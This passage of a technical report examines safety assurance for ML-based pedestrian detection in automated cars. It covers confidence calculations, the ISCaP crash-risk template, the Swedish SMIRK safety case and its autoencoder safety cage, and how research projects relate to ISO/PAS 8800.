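The missing claim also makes the calculated belief in G1 unreliable. If engineers were completely certain of E1 and E2, they would calculate complete certainty in G1, even though G1 does not follow from those two claims. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the combined value as an upper bound, or as one more claim that needs support. A belief of 0.95 in each of E1 and E2 gives a combined value of 0.90, which falls to 0.72 if the belief in E3 is 0.8. Engineers can calculate this correction only after they notice that E3 is missing.

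The argument is valid, but its premises would be false for any detector likely to go into a car. For simplicity, Cheng and colleagues formalised E1 as the extremely strong premise that whatever holds for the network's behaviour on all training images also holds throughout the ODD, which is not true of any real dataset. E2 is nearly as demanding, because a single missed pedestrian in the training images leaves a label uncovered and makes E2 false. A realistic version would have to replace "always" with probabilities, and sample size would then limit the argument again.

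The enlarged boxes also have a drawback. A person 60 cm wide would get a box 1.14 metres wide, so a few people at the kerb could appear to block the lane.

### Completeness and thresholds

A theorem prover can reveal gaps between written claims, but it can't detect a weakness that nobody has thought of. The project's list of safety concerns has the same limitation, and it gives no thresholds. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a software engineering institute, raised both objections. They suspected that both problems arise because most arguments leave the criterion for acceptable risk implicit or mix several criteria.

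Their alternative splits the assurance case into two claims near the top. The first is that, with a stated level of confidence, the probability of a dangerous error is below a fixed target, which engineers could derive from how well people perform the same task. The second is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the developers have taken every further measure whose benefit justifies its cost.

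Each claim compensates for a weakness in the other. A traffic-sign recogniser that misclassifies one stop sign in 200 may be as good as current technology allows and still be unfit for an automated car. Developers with only a fixed target could stop as soon as they reached it, even if a cheap change would halve the remaining errors.

For the second claim, the researchers go through the stages of development instead of a list of weaknesses. It is easier to show that a list of stages is complete. With this approach, developers also don't need a separate threshold for each measure. For example, they don't need to know what share of neurons a test should activate, because they can stop testing when further tests bring too little improvement to justify their cost.

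A complete list of stages does not guarantee complete work within each stage. Someone who forgot umbrellas when listing weaknesses will probably forget them in the data stage too. Weighing costs against benefits also requires estimating the benefit, which developers often cannot measure for a single change in training.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains why it is difficult to extend the existing safety standards with a table of measures for machine learning. Industrial standards prescribe measures against software faults for each safety integrity level (SIL), the counterpart of the ASIL used for cars, but never specify how effective these measures have to be. Nobody can therefore check whether a new measure for a DNN is as effective as an old one for conventional code.

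At the highest level, SIL 4, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of common learned classifiers much higher, between one in ten and one in 1,000. They propose that manufacturers use an assurance case to argue why their chosen measures are enough for the particular system. An auditor could then examine this reasoning, which the tables in a standard leave implicit.

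KI Absicherung's engineers could partly answer this objection, because they never relied on the list alone. They also measured the detector's miss rate, which can expose a weakness that is not on the list. If the detector fails on people with umbrellas, those people count as misses even if nobody listed umbrellas. But the miss rate can expose an unforeseen weakness only if the test images contain that case, and the partners generated many of those images from their own description of the junction.

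Their reply on thresholds is weaker. They thought a convincing assurance case is possible if the system's design explicitly allows for the detector's weaknesses and the engineers can determine the remaining failures with enough confidence. This still leaves open how much risk is acceptable. They also left the question of how to combine and balance numerical and qualitative evidence to future research.

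### From missed frames to crashes

Even if society agreed on a limit, such as a maximum number of crashes per million kilometres, engineers would still need to know how well the detector must perform to meet it. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from an earlier set of templates. One claim limits the vehicle to 89 crashes per million miles, and another states that a network correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of images. The templates don't show how that percentage affects the crash rate.

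They found the pedestrian requirements by Gauerhof and colleagues compelling but saw no general method behind them. Valeo had started from these requirements when it began to collect metrics for KI Absicherung's argument.

To fill the gap, Salay and colleagues proposed a template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It starts from hazardous misperception patterns, which combine a driving scenario with a sequence of perception errors that can cause a crash in it. For each pattern,

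crash risk = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the scenario occurs, the misperception rate is how often the dangerous sequence occurs in that scenario, and the crash rate is how often the sequence then ends in a crash. The total risk is the sum over all patterns plus a remainder for anything the engineers overlooked. The template also breaks down the misperception rate by conditions that make perception harder, such as rain or crowds.

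The researchers worked through one pattern, in which a car approaches a stopped car and the detector misses it. The detector, PointPillars, processes ten frames of lidar data per second. A tracker retains the stopped car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. The researchers found from simulations and physical calculations that interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can be enough for a crash. For a crash to happen, the detector therefore has to miss the car in at least 14 frames during an approach of up to 55 frames. They measured the miss rates on KITTI and counted a scene as crowded if it had more than ten objects within 40 metres.

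| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit of the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Upper limit of their share of all scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighted by these shares, the probability of a dangerous sequence is at most 1 in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume that every such sequence ends in a crash and that the car approaches a stopped car once every 500 metres. This gives an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, or one crash every 5,000 kilometres, which no manufacturer could accept. The limit rests on several pessimistic assumptions, so it does not predict the actual crash rate, but it is a reason to improve the evidence.

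Crowded scenes are the place to begin, because they contribute almost 90 percent of the calculated risk. Their share is this high, despite a slightly lower measured miss rate, because 67 frames leave a great deal of uncertainty. If the researchers had tested the same detector on 1,479 crowded frames and found the same 4.5 percent miss rate, the limit would have fallen to about one crash every 44,000 kilometres.

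Engineers can also use the template from the top down. If they allowed one crash of this type per ten million kilometres, the formula would give a maximum miss rate of about 4.2 percent per frame. This limit is surprisingly high because the formula treats misses in different frames as independent.

Salay and colleagues say this assumption fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were unusual in this way, the car using the detector could crash about once every 500 kilometres, while the average miss rate per frame would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. Pedestrians' shapes and clothing make them more varied than cars, so a version of the template for KI Absicherung's detector would need separate calculations for people the detector persistently misses.

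The template uses the remainder for overlooked patterns to address the problem of completeness. The researchers suggest deriving it from a US classification of situations before crashes, which covers 99.4 percent of reported crashes involving light vehicles. But those crashes involved human drivers, and an automated car may crash in situations that people handle easily, which would hardly appear in the statistics. In the worked case, the researchers left the remainder as an unknown.

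ISCaP still links the detector's errors to the vehicle's behaviour more explicitly than the project's argument did. Valeo's loss scenarios describe in words how a missed pedestrian can lead to a failure to brake, whereas ISCaP requires a number for each step. When developers retrain the network, they can also keep the structure of the ISCaP argument and mainly have to measure the miss rates again. However, Salay and colleagues acknowledge that they used confidence intervals for only some of the claims, and that the template needs a systematic treatment of confidence throughout.

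### Methods for judging confidence since 2025

Recent work on confidence mostly concerns assurance cases in general. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates how much work three methods require. The Dempster–Shafer method it examines resembles Valeo's. For each piece of evidence, an expert rates how acceptable the claim is and how certain that judgement is, both on five-point scales.

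The third method is Diemert and Weber's own, introduced in *Certus* (2025). It uses nine levels with names such as "reject" and "certain" instead of probabilities, and the engineers write a rule for each step of the argument. One possible rule is to take the lowest level among the supporting claims. This rule prevents five reports on the same images from raising the result, but it also prevents five independent reports from doing so.

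For an argument with about 350 elements, the estimates for average use are:

| Method | Decisions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian belief network | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 26 |

These hours come from a model in which Diemert and Weber assumed that each judgement about a piece of evidence takes five minutes. That may be enough to check whether someone has approved a document, but it is far too little to judge a robustness test of a DNN. In the first half of 2022, Valeo held four workshops just to understand what the measures in the brittleness workstream contributed to safety. If each of the model's 132 pieces of evidence took an expert one day, the assessment would take 132 working days, and retraining the detector could make some of it obsolete.

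Few practitioners use such calculations. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory as a way to gain confidence. The paper applies a different quantitative method to an AI system outside the car industry. According to the paper, this method should allow useful comparisons even if it cannot give an absolute probability for the top claim.

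In its last application of Dempster–Shafer theory, Valeo also made a comparison, assessing the robustness of an ordinary network and one trained with AugMix against two types of disturbance at three strengths each. If both networks are tested on the same images, an unrepresentative test set affects both results, and some of the error may cancel out when engineers compare them. The comparison can therefore give engineers a good reason to prefer one network, even when they cannot say whether either is safe enough for the car.

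## The Swedish SMIRK project's complete safety case

A Swedish group much smaller than KI Absicherung completed and published a full safety case for one function, SMIRK, which brakes for pedestrians in an emergency and exists only in a simulator. KI Absicherung's partners, by contrast, worked on their argument without trying to prove a particular detector safe.

SMIRK came out of SMILE III, which had no connection with the German project family. The research institute RISE coordinated SMILE III, with the companies QRTECH, Semcon, Combitech, Infotiv and ESI Nordics as partners. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, contributed SEK 6.1 million between April 2020 and March 2022, according to its *SMILE III Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems*. RISE's *SMILE III* gives a total budget of SEK 12.4 million, roughly €1.2 million, or 3 percent of KI Absicherung's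 budget.

Two earlier SMILE projects had settled on the idea of a safety cage, a monitor that rejects unfamiliar input. *Public Report SMILE III*, by Borg, Bui and colleagues, explains that the preliminary SOTIF specification covered what engineers have to achieve but not how to achieve it. To fill that gap, the group turned to a method from the University of York.

### AMLAS and its six stages

The method is called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a process that runs alongside development and provides reusable argument patterns in Goal Structuring Notation. Each stage ends with an argument, and the six arguments together form the safety case for the learned component. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) report how they applied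 AMLAS to SMIRK in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

| Stage | What the developers do | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet | brake for pedestrians on a collision course, and for nothing else |
| 2. Requirements | turn these into requirements on the component | two safety requirements, refined into six on performance and four on robustness |
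| 3. Data | derive data requirements and create separate datasets | 20 data requirements, three datasets |
| 4. Learning | train the network and test it internally | a standard detector, trained from scratch |
| 5. Verification | test it on data that played no part in development | tests led by Infotiv engineers who had not worked on the network |
| 6. Deployment | integrate it and test the whole system | 38 simulated scenarios, plus random variations |

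AMLAS yields 34 documents and other work products, from the system description to the log of known errors. It is designed for networks trained on labelled examples before deployment. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) adds that its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. AMLAS follows the stages of development and leaves developers to identify the weaknesses, whereas KI Absicherung organised its evidence around weaknesses such as brittleness.

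The group combined SOTIF and AMLAS without much trouble. They built a prototype first, then followed the SOTIF process, including a hazard analysis, to write the requirements for the whole system of sensors, software and brakes. AMLAS starts from such requirements and covers the machine-learned component in detail. Both processes are iterative, so developers can return to an earlier step if a test fails. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements and the data specification, first individually and then in a meeting.

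### An empty country road

SMIRK's radar scans for objects ahead. If the car would hit one within four seconds at the current speeds and directions, the latest camera image goes to the pedestrian detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the detection, the car brakes with full force. At the top permitted speed of 70 km/h, the car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which is consistent with the 80-metre range in most of the performance requirements.

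SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow. It covers a single-lane asphalt road through green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The ODD excludes people sitting or lying on the road.

SMIRK is a driver-assistance function, and its hazard analysis depends on having a driver. Missing a pedestrian may be fatal, but Borg and colleagues rated the hazard as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. In the opposite error, which they called "ghost braking", the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. A design that discards doubtful detections is therefore defensible in SMIRK, but it would be much more dangerous in KI Absicherung's car, which had no driver to brake instead.

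### One requirement, followed to its result

The published case makes it possible to trace a single requirement all the way down:

1. System requirement: SMIRK starts emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. Requirement on the detector: it identifies pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision.
3. Measurable limit: it misses no more than 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
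4. Data requirement: the images include every type of pedestrian found in the ODD.
5. Test: the Infotiv engineers run the detector on the verification data and also calculate separate results for men, women and children.
6. Result: a miss rate of 0.18 percent without the safety cage and 3.2 percent with it.

The limit in step 3 was inspired by an earlier study of monitors, not derived from an acceptable number of accidents. The matching target of 93 percent accuracy comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Many of the other requirements are adapted from those that Gauerhof and colleagues wrote for pedestrian crossings. Valeo also started from those requirements in KI Absicherung.

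Step 4 is less strict than it looks. Borg and colleagues took the types of pedestrian from the catalogue of their simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, which had eight usable figures: three women, three men, a boy and a male construction worker. The data cover every type of pedestrian in the ODD because the ODD contains only those the simulator can show.

Each figure appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, while the car with the camera stood still. A further 100 scenarios showed cubes, cones and other simple shapes that SMIRK should ignore. The images and labels total about 185 gigabytes. The detector, YOLOv5s, is a small off-the-shelf network with about 7.5 million parameters.

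The group used three of the figures only in the development data, two only in the internal tests and three only in the verification data. Separating them is good practice, but it means the 208,884 verification images show just three people: a woman in business clothes, the boy and the construction worker.

| Requirement | Limit in the results | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
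| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone fails the limit on false positives, but with the cage it meets all four limits. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, within the 50 cm limit.

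The 3 percent limit in the last row does not match the requirement as written, which says that 99 percent of five-image runs must contain no more than one miss and so allows only 1 percent of bad runs. The complete component, at 2.3 percent, meets the limit in the results table but not the one in the requirement. Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference. It may be a slip, but a safety case is supposed to make this kind of link checkable.

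### The safety cage and the construction worker

The main part of the cage is an autoencoder, which rejects images that it reconstructs poorly, much like Valeo's monitor. Simple rules also check, for example, that a detected pedestrian is not in mid-air.

The group first fed the autoencoder whole camera images. This looked promising for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road made too little difference to the total error. The group then cut out the area around each detection and stretched it to the proportions of an average pedestrian, which worked better. The results were still unreliable at close range, so the cage ignores anything less than 10 metres away.

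In the verification tests, the cage rejected all the simple shapes. Within 80 metres it removed 307 of the 330 false positives, but it also discarded 2,762 correct detections, all of them within 50 metres. The results for each group of images show which pedestrians it wrongly rejected.

| Verification images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the cage |
|---|---|---|
| Men (only the construction worker) | 54 | 2,600 |
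| Women (only the woman in business clothes) | 74 | 87 |
| Children (only the boy) | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Pedestrians at the edge of the image | 165 | 226 |

The boy accounts for the most misses, but nearly all of them happened at more than 80 metres, beyond the range the requirements cover. Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group and show that the detector's results for them still meet the limits, with a miss rate of 0.81 percent within 50 metres.

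The construction worker is the more serious case. The cage added 2,546 misses for him, and each figure appears in roughly 30,000 images within 50 metres, so his miss rate in that range must be between 8 and 9 percent, above the 7 percent limit. The component meets that limit only on average over the three figures. His miss rate also conflicts with the robustness requirement that the component identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The cage probably added these misses because the autoencoder had been trained only on people in casual and business clothes. The log of known errors includes children and people at the edge of the image but omits the construction worker.

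Detection of pedestrians at the edge of the image fell short even without the cage. The detector found 84 percent of them on its own and 78 percent with the cage. The paper calls this group "occluded", but they are people entering or leaving the camera's view. The ODD contains no objects that could hide them.

Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in all later images. Wrongly rejecting the construction worker once would therefore cancel the braking for the whole encounter.

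The tests of the complete system did not reveal this. From 2,430 combinations of conditions, the group selected 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit the pedestrian at almost full speed. In the other, braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. SMIRK also passed the 13 scenarios with simple shapes and the randomly varied versions of all 38 scenarios.

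The construction worker appears in only four of the 25 scenarios, or eight with the variations. Even if the cage wrongly rejected him in 9 percent of encounters, there would be a nearly one in two chance that it would not reject him in any of the eight.

### What "SMIRK is safe" means

The paper's title sounds bolder than its conclusion. Borg and colleagues claim to have shown how to provide sufficient evidence that the machine learning in SMIRK is safe within its ODD. They do not claim that a car with SMIRK would be safe, and RISE forbids its use in real vehicles. The safety case covers only the pedestrian recognition component. For everything else, the group assumed that development met ISO 26262.

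The simulator gives all pedestrians the same radar signature and all the simple shapes another, cruder one, so the system tests might have turned out differently with realistic signatures. The group expects that its requirements would carry over to a real car, but that the data and deployment stages would change the most.

One of its lessons also concerns the simulator. On a real road, a camera records bins, signposts and shadows that the detector has to learn to ignore, but a simulated scene contains only what the scripts put there. The detector learned to tell pedestrians from simple shapes only after the group added images of a cylinder to the training data. How to specify such negative examples for synthetic data remained an open question.

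The team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what its metrics meant. If the detector draws too small a box around a real person, this counts as a false positive, even though braking would be the right reaction. Newcomers found this hard to accept, and Borg and colleagues recommend internal training. The team chose a simple score for selecting the best version of the network because a more refined one would have been harder to explain to an assessor.

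The companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the group removed most traces of who had contributed what. This is a loss for a safety case, because an assessor would want to know who was responsible for each piece of evidence.

### SMIRK beside KI Absicherung

KI Absicherung examined roughly 80 safety measures, while SMIRK had one detector and one safety cage. SMIRK's published tests include nothing comparable to KI Absicherung's work on noise, blur or adversarial images. Someone looking for ways to find or reduce a particular weakness will learn much more from the German project.

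SMIRK's safety case is more complete than the German partners' work. It documents every step from the hazard to the brakes, whereas they worked through parts of their argument and had to leave some pieces out. The case is complete in the sense that all 34 items exist, but not every item is convincing, as the five-image requirement and the construction worker show. It also contains no estimate of how much confidence the evidence deserves, a question Valeo at least began to address.

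The projects differ just as much in openness. KI Absicherung published a dataset, SynPeDS, while the Swedish group released its code, trained network, images, test reports and safety argument, so outsiders can rerun the tests and dispute the conclusions. Readers can see the weakness with the construction worker only because Borg and colleagues published their results for each group.

KI Absicherung's urban junctions are a more realistic and far harder setting than SMIRK's empty road in sunshine. SMIRK's world has no umbrellas or vans, so the scene of the woman with the umbrella behind the van could not occur in it. Even in this simple setting, the safety case for one component fills dozens of pages. The same approach would not simply extend to a junction, because most of SMIRK's shortcuts, such as listing every type of pedestrian, would no longer be available.

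### Later use and criticism

*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, promotes its method as a way to produce a compelling safety case. SMIRK is a useful outside check on this claim because Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first complete application of the method without any of its inventors. They did invite the inventors to give a workshop, so the project was not fully independent.

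*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists SMIRK and a trajectory predictor from Baidu's Apollo software among the driving systems to which researchers have applied such assurance methods. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the six stages of AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, using a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles.

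*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) criticises AMLAS for offering no software support for building a case or keeping it up to date when the requirements or the system change. If someone retrained SMIRK's autoencoder with pictures of construction workers, most of the test results would be out of date, and people would have to work out by hand which of the 34 items to revise.

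The Swedish group has since moved on to smaller vehicles. According to Vinnova's *Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems* (2023), SMILE IV is to transfer the earlier projects' safety practices to transport robots in factories and delivery robots in public spaces. The project, whose partners include Volvo Group, began in September 2023 and is due to end in November 2026. The partners also plan to combine simulated and real data, which SMIRK did not have to do.

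## What reached the standards and later projects

KI Absicherung's partners wanted the whole industry to accept their method, and a standard is the usual way to achieve that. Ideas like theirs appear in later standards and projects, but could have got there by several routes. The clearest case is stated adoption, where the people behind a later document or project say they used the results. Documented participation, where the same people or organisations worked on both, makes influence likely but doesn't show what they carried over. Similar content without either connection is only resemblance, because both may have drawn on earlier research.

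### From a work package to the ISO working group

One of the project's work packages dealt only with standards bodies and certification authorities. Under the plan Nagel describes, the work package's staff would find the relevant committees, select results for them, set up a process for releasing these results, and maintain a communication schedule. They would also answer committees' enquiries and, where possible, encourage others to found new committees. The specialists working on the safety argument and the test strategy would supply the content.

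Nagel also reports that the partners used their results in exchanges with standards bodies to support a future standard on AI functions. At the end of 2022, Valeo and other partners were helping to write ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety in road vehicles. Nagel does not name the other partners or specify the results. In June 2022, Fraunhofer IAIS had announced that the consortium intended to send results to the ISO/PAS 8800 committee and to ASAM, the association that maintains the OpenDRIVE and OpenSCENARIO formats. The announcement does not specify the results either, so it does not establish what the committees received.

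The best-documented link to the standards is Simon Burton, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on assurance cases for machine learning that the project built on. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Portrait of Simon Burton* (2023), he was Director of Vehicle Systems Safety at Bosch before he joined Fraunhofer IKS in September 2020. Bosch and Fraunhofer IKS were both partners in KI Absicherung. Hüger's slide on the evidence workstreams cites a forthcoming paper by Burton and others, and the programme in Fraunhofer IKS (2022) lists Burton as a speaker at the project's final event, on the outlook for standardisation "from the ISO perspective". The University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024) lists him as convenor of the ISO working group and project lead for ISO/PAS 8800.

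The working group and the project also overlapped in time. On 16 September 2021, Hüger listed a proposed ISO document on AI safety in road vehicles among the work in progress. Eight days later, when KI Absicherung still had nine months to run, ISO (2021) submitted a presentation on the working group's activities to GRVA, a United Nations working party on automated vehicles.

Burton led the work on the standard, and his participation in the project is documented, but that doesn't mean the standard's ideas came from the project. He started publishing on this kind of argument two years before KI Absicherung began, so his own earlier work could explain why the standard and the project resemble each other.

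### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO published the 172-page *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* in December 2024. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which requires less agreement than a full International Standard. It applies to production vehicles, except mopeds, that use AI in a safety-related electrical or electronic system. It focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods, such as DNNs.

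The scope includes three causes of unsafe behaviour in a car's AI parts: insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It therefore combines causes that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 divide between them, as in the example of the woman with the umbrella.

According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It does not replace either standard. ISO 21448 concerns functions that depend on awareness of the car's surroundings, but ISO/PAS 8800 also covers other AI functions, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

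One annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another is about identifying the software units in a neural network. The standard requires tests of individual software units, but for a DNN it is not obvious whether a unit is one layer, the code that runs the network, or the whole trained network.

ISO also sets out a reference life cycle for AI safety. The main clauses cover deriving requirements, choosing an architecture and safety measures, managing data, testing, analysing weaknesses, and supervising the system in operation. Engineers are supposed to reduce risk iteratively, much as the project's evidence workstreams returned to their catalogue of measures when a test failed. The clauses don't cover hazard and risk analysis for the whole vehicle, which engineers still have to carry out under other standards.

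The clause on data divides work on a dataset into seven activities. Applied to pedestrians with umbrellas, they might look like this:

1. Safety analysis: engineers notice that a dataset without umbrellas could produce a detector that misses people under them.
2. Requirements: they demand at least 2,000 pedestrians with umbrellas, half of them in poor light.
3. Design: they decide how many of these images should come from recordings and how many from a simulator.
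4. Implementation: they collect, generate and label the images.
5. Verification: they check whether the dataset meets the requirements, for example by counting the umbrellas and checking a sample of the labels.
6. Validation: they check whether the dataset suits its purpose, for example whether the simulated umbrellas resemble real ones.
7. Maintenance: they update the dataset when the camera, the region or the conditions of use change.

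KI Absicherung's own data show why verification needs to be a separate activity. Two companies supplied synthetic images, and the project had a common label specification from November 2019. According to Nagel, the deliveries still did not fully follow it in the first half of 2021, so the partners could not completely combine them. The partners wrote scripts to repair the labels, including "fixes for fixes", but an error in one delivery's projection data still prevented its 3D boxes from being drawn in the images.

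### The standard beside the project's work

The published contents and introduction of ISO/PAS 8800 have much in common with the project's approach.

| Topic | KI Absicherung | ISO/PAS 8800 | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | faults lead to insufficiencies in the network, which lead to failures | a cause-and-effect chain and classes of root causes | documented participation through Burton |
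| Evidence | four categories, from failure rates to controls during operation | a section on categories of evidence | documented participation through Burton |
| Assurance argument | diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation and reusable patterns | a clause on assurance arguments and a 14-page example of their structure | documented participation through Burton |
| From hazards to requirements | loss scenarios found with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | an annex with an STPA example | resemblance only |
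| Data | a structured description of the ODD and a pattern for representativeness | a dataset life cycle | resemblance only |
| Redundancy and simulation | components that check the detector; synthetic test images | architectural measures; virtual and physical testing | resemblance only; ISO names another source |

The project's work and ISO's are most alike in their causal models. ISO uses its model to identify the causes of functional insufficiencies and to derive safety requirements and risk reduction measures. It applies these measures during design and operation, the same two stages at which the project's engineers intervened. However, the project had adapted its model from research on dependable computing, which everyone on the committee could also have read.

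The entries on evidence are harder to interpret. A heading about categories of evidence is consistent with the project's four categories, but it would also fit a different set. STPA is an established technique in many industries, so its appearance in both places is weak evidence of influence.

According to its introduction, the ISO document harmonises concepts from an annex to ISO 21448 and from a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification on automated driving. For virtual testing and redundancy, it adapts the general framework of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI and functional safety in all industries. The introduction does not mention KI Absicherung. Standards seldom credit research projects, so this is weak evidence against an influence, but it does rule out describing the link as adoption acknowledged by ISO.

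On data, some of the influence ran from the standard to the research. The sister project KI Data Tooling used the emerging data requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 to assess its methods. The committee and the researchers were working at the same time, so a similarity between their finished texts does not show who had the idea first.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the period after the car goes on sale in more detail than the project did. Manufacturers are expected to collect field data, re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically, and plan how to retrain, test, approve and deploy the system again. KI Absicherung worked mainly on the argument for one version of a detector and on monitors that check it while the car is driving. Another clause concerns confidence in the software used to develop a model, since a fault in the training software can harm every network trained with it.

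### The safety concerns after the project

In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch made the most direct claim of influence on ISO/PAS 8800, writing that the concept of safety concerns had already inspired it and other upcoming standards. Abrecht and one of her co-authors had worked on Bosch's 2020 list, which KI Absicherung combined with two others, so they were well placed to know but were also describing the success of their own idea.

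The term "safety concern" does not appear in any heading of the published document. ISO uses the terms "root causes", "output insufficiencies" and "safety-related properties" instead. These may cover the same idea, because an engineer looking for the root cause of a missed pedestrian would consider many of the same things, such as poor labels or images unlike the training data. This claim would be stronger if it came from the committee.

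Abrecht and colleagues also refined the concerns using feedback from safety and domain experts, and added another way of grouping them so that teams from different fields could work on them together. This continues one of KI Absicherung's aims, which was to create a common language for machine-learning specialists and safety engineers. However, better grouping does not solve the problem of completeness.

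### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to manufacturers

ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for a safety argument that each manufacturer constructs for its own system. It does not set a general maximum miss rate for pedestrian detectors. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for a standard to specify the detailed characteristics that would make the remaining risk acceptable.

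The document does have sections on designing thresholds and on the role of numerical targets beside qualitative arguments, questions that KI Absicherung's engineers had left open. Manufacturers following the same guidance on how to derive a limit could still reach different limits. Suppose one manufacturer argues for at most one miss in 1,000 encounters and another for one in 10,000. If each car meets 50 relevant pedestrians a day, the first manufacturer's detector would be allowed to miss someone every 20 days and the second's every 200 days. An assessor would have to compare the two arguments, including what the rest of each car does after a miss.

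A single limit on the rate of missed pedestrians would be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. Missing a pedestrian is less likely to be fatal when the car is moving at walking pace in a car park than at 50 km/h, and a second sensor may catch most of the camera's misses in one car but not in another. But the lack of a fixed limit makes the assessor's job much harder. Checking a measured rate against a printed limit takes minutes, whereas judging whether somebody has justified a limit requires expertise in machine learning, safety and traffic.

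Thomas and Conrad (2025) write in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that no industry has a universal set of rules for safety-critical machine learning. They value the advice on system architecture in ISO/PAS 8800 but call it generic, since engineers still have to work out the failure modes and hazards of their own application.

ISO also leaves out guidelines for software tools that use AI. That gap could become important for datasets, because developers increasingly use neural networks to label images. If such a tool overlooks children behind parked cars, they can go unlabeled in both the training and test data.

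### Other standards and the coming revisions

ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, and the committee plans to turn it into a series. ISO's *New work items* (2026) includes a February proposal for a first part on definitions and concepts. By March, ISO (2026) had listed this part as a preliminary project that would supply the common vocabulary for an "ISO 8800 series". Work on a companion report began on 2 June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. Worked examples would help manufacturers, since the present document leaves so much to the individual safety argument.

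ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are also being revised. Both revisions began in 2025 and focus mainly on requirements for software and AI-based systems, according to *Jahresbericht 2025* (2025), the annual report of DIN's German standards committee for cars and mobility. Hüger mentioned discussion about a third edition of ISO 26262 in 2021. That revision is now under way, but nothing so far links its content to KI Absicherung.

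The industry association VDA, which initiated the KI Familie, also funds and runs this DIN committee, and one of the committee's working groups mirrors the ISO group on AI. Project partners therefore have a short route into standards work. But DIN reports that companies now often prioritize product development over standards because they lack staff and money, so access may not be enough.

The evidence for other standards is thinner:

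- ISO/TS 5083, on the safety of automated driving systems, was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, and ISO published it in 2025. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so any influence from the project would be indirect.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469 has been available since 2024. Hüger listed it among the documents that mattered to the project, which shows interest in it and nothing more.
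- For ASAM's standards, the announcement of June 2022 shows only an intention to contribute. The project was certainly a user, since it described its roads and scenarios in ASAM formats.

### Valeo's plans for its products

Nagel also lists the products in which Valeo intended to use its results, all planned for 2025 or later. Camera-based pedestrian detection would go into the parking system Park4U. Detection of unfamiliar weather was meant for Cruise4U. Drive4U would combine camera and lidar to locate pedestrians in cities. Valeo's experience with simulated lidar data would help with its Scala sensor.

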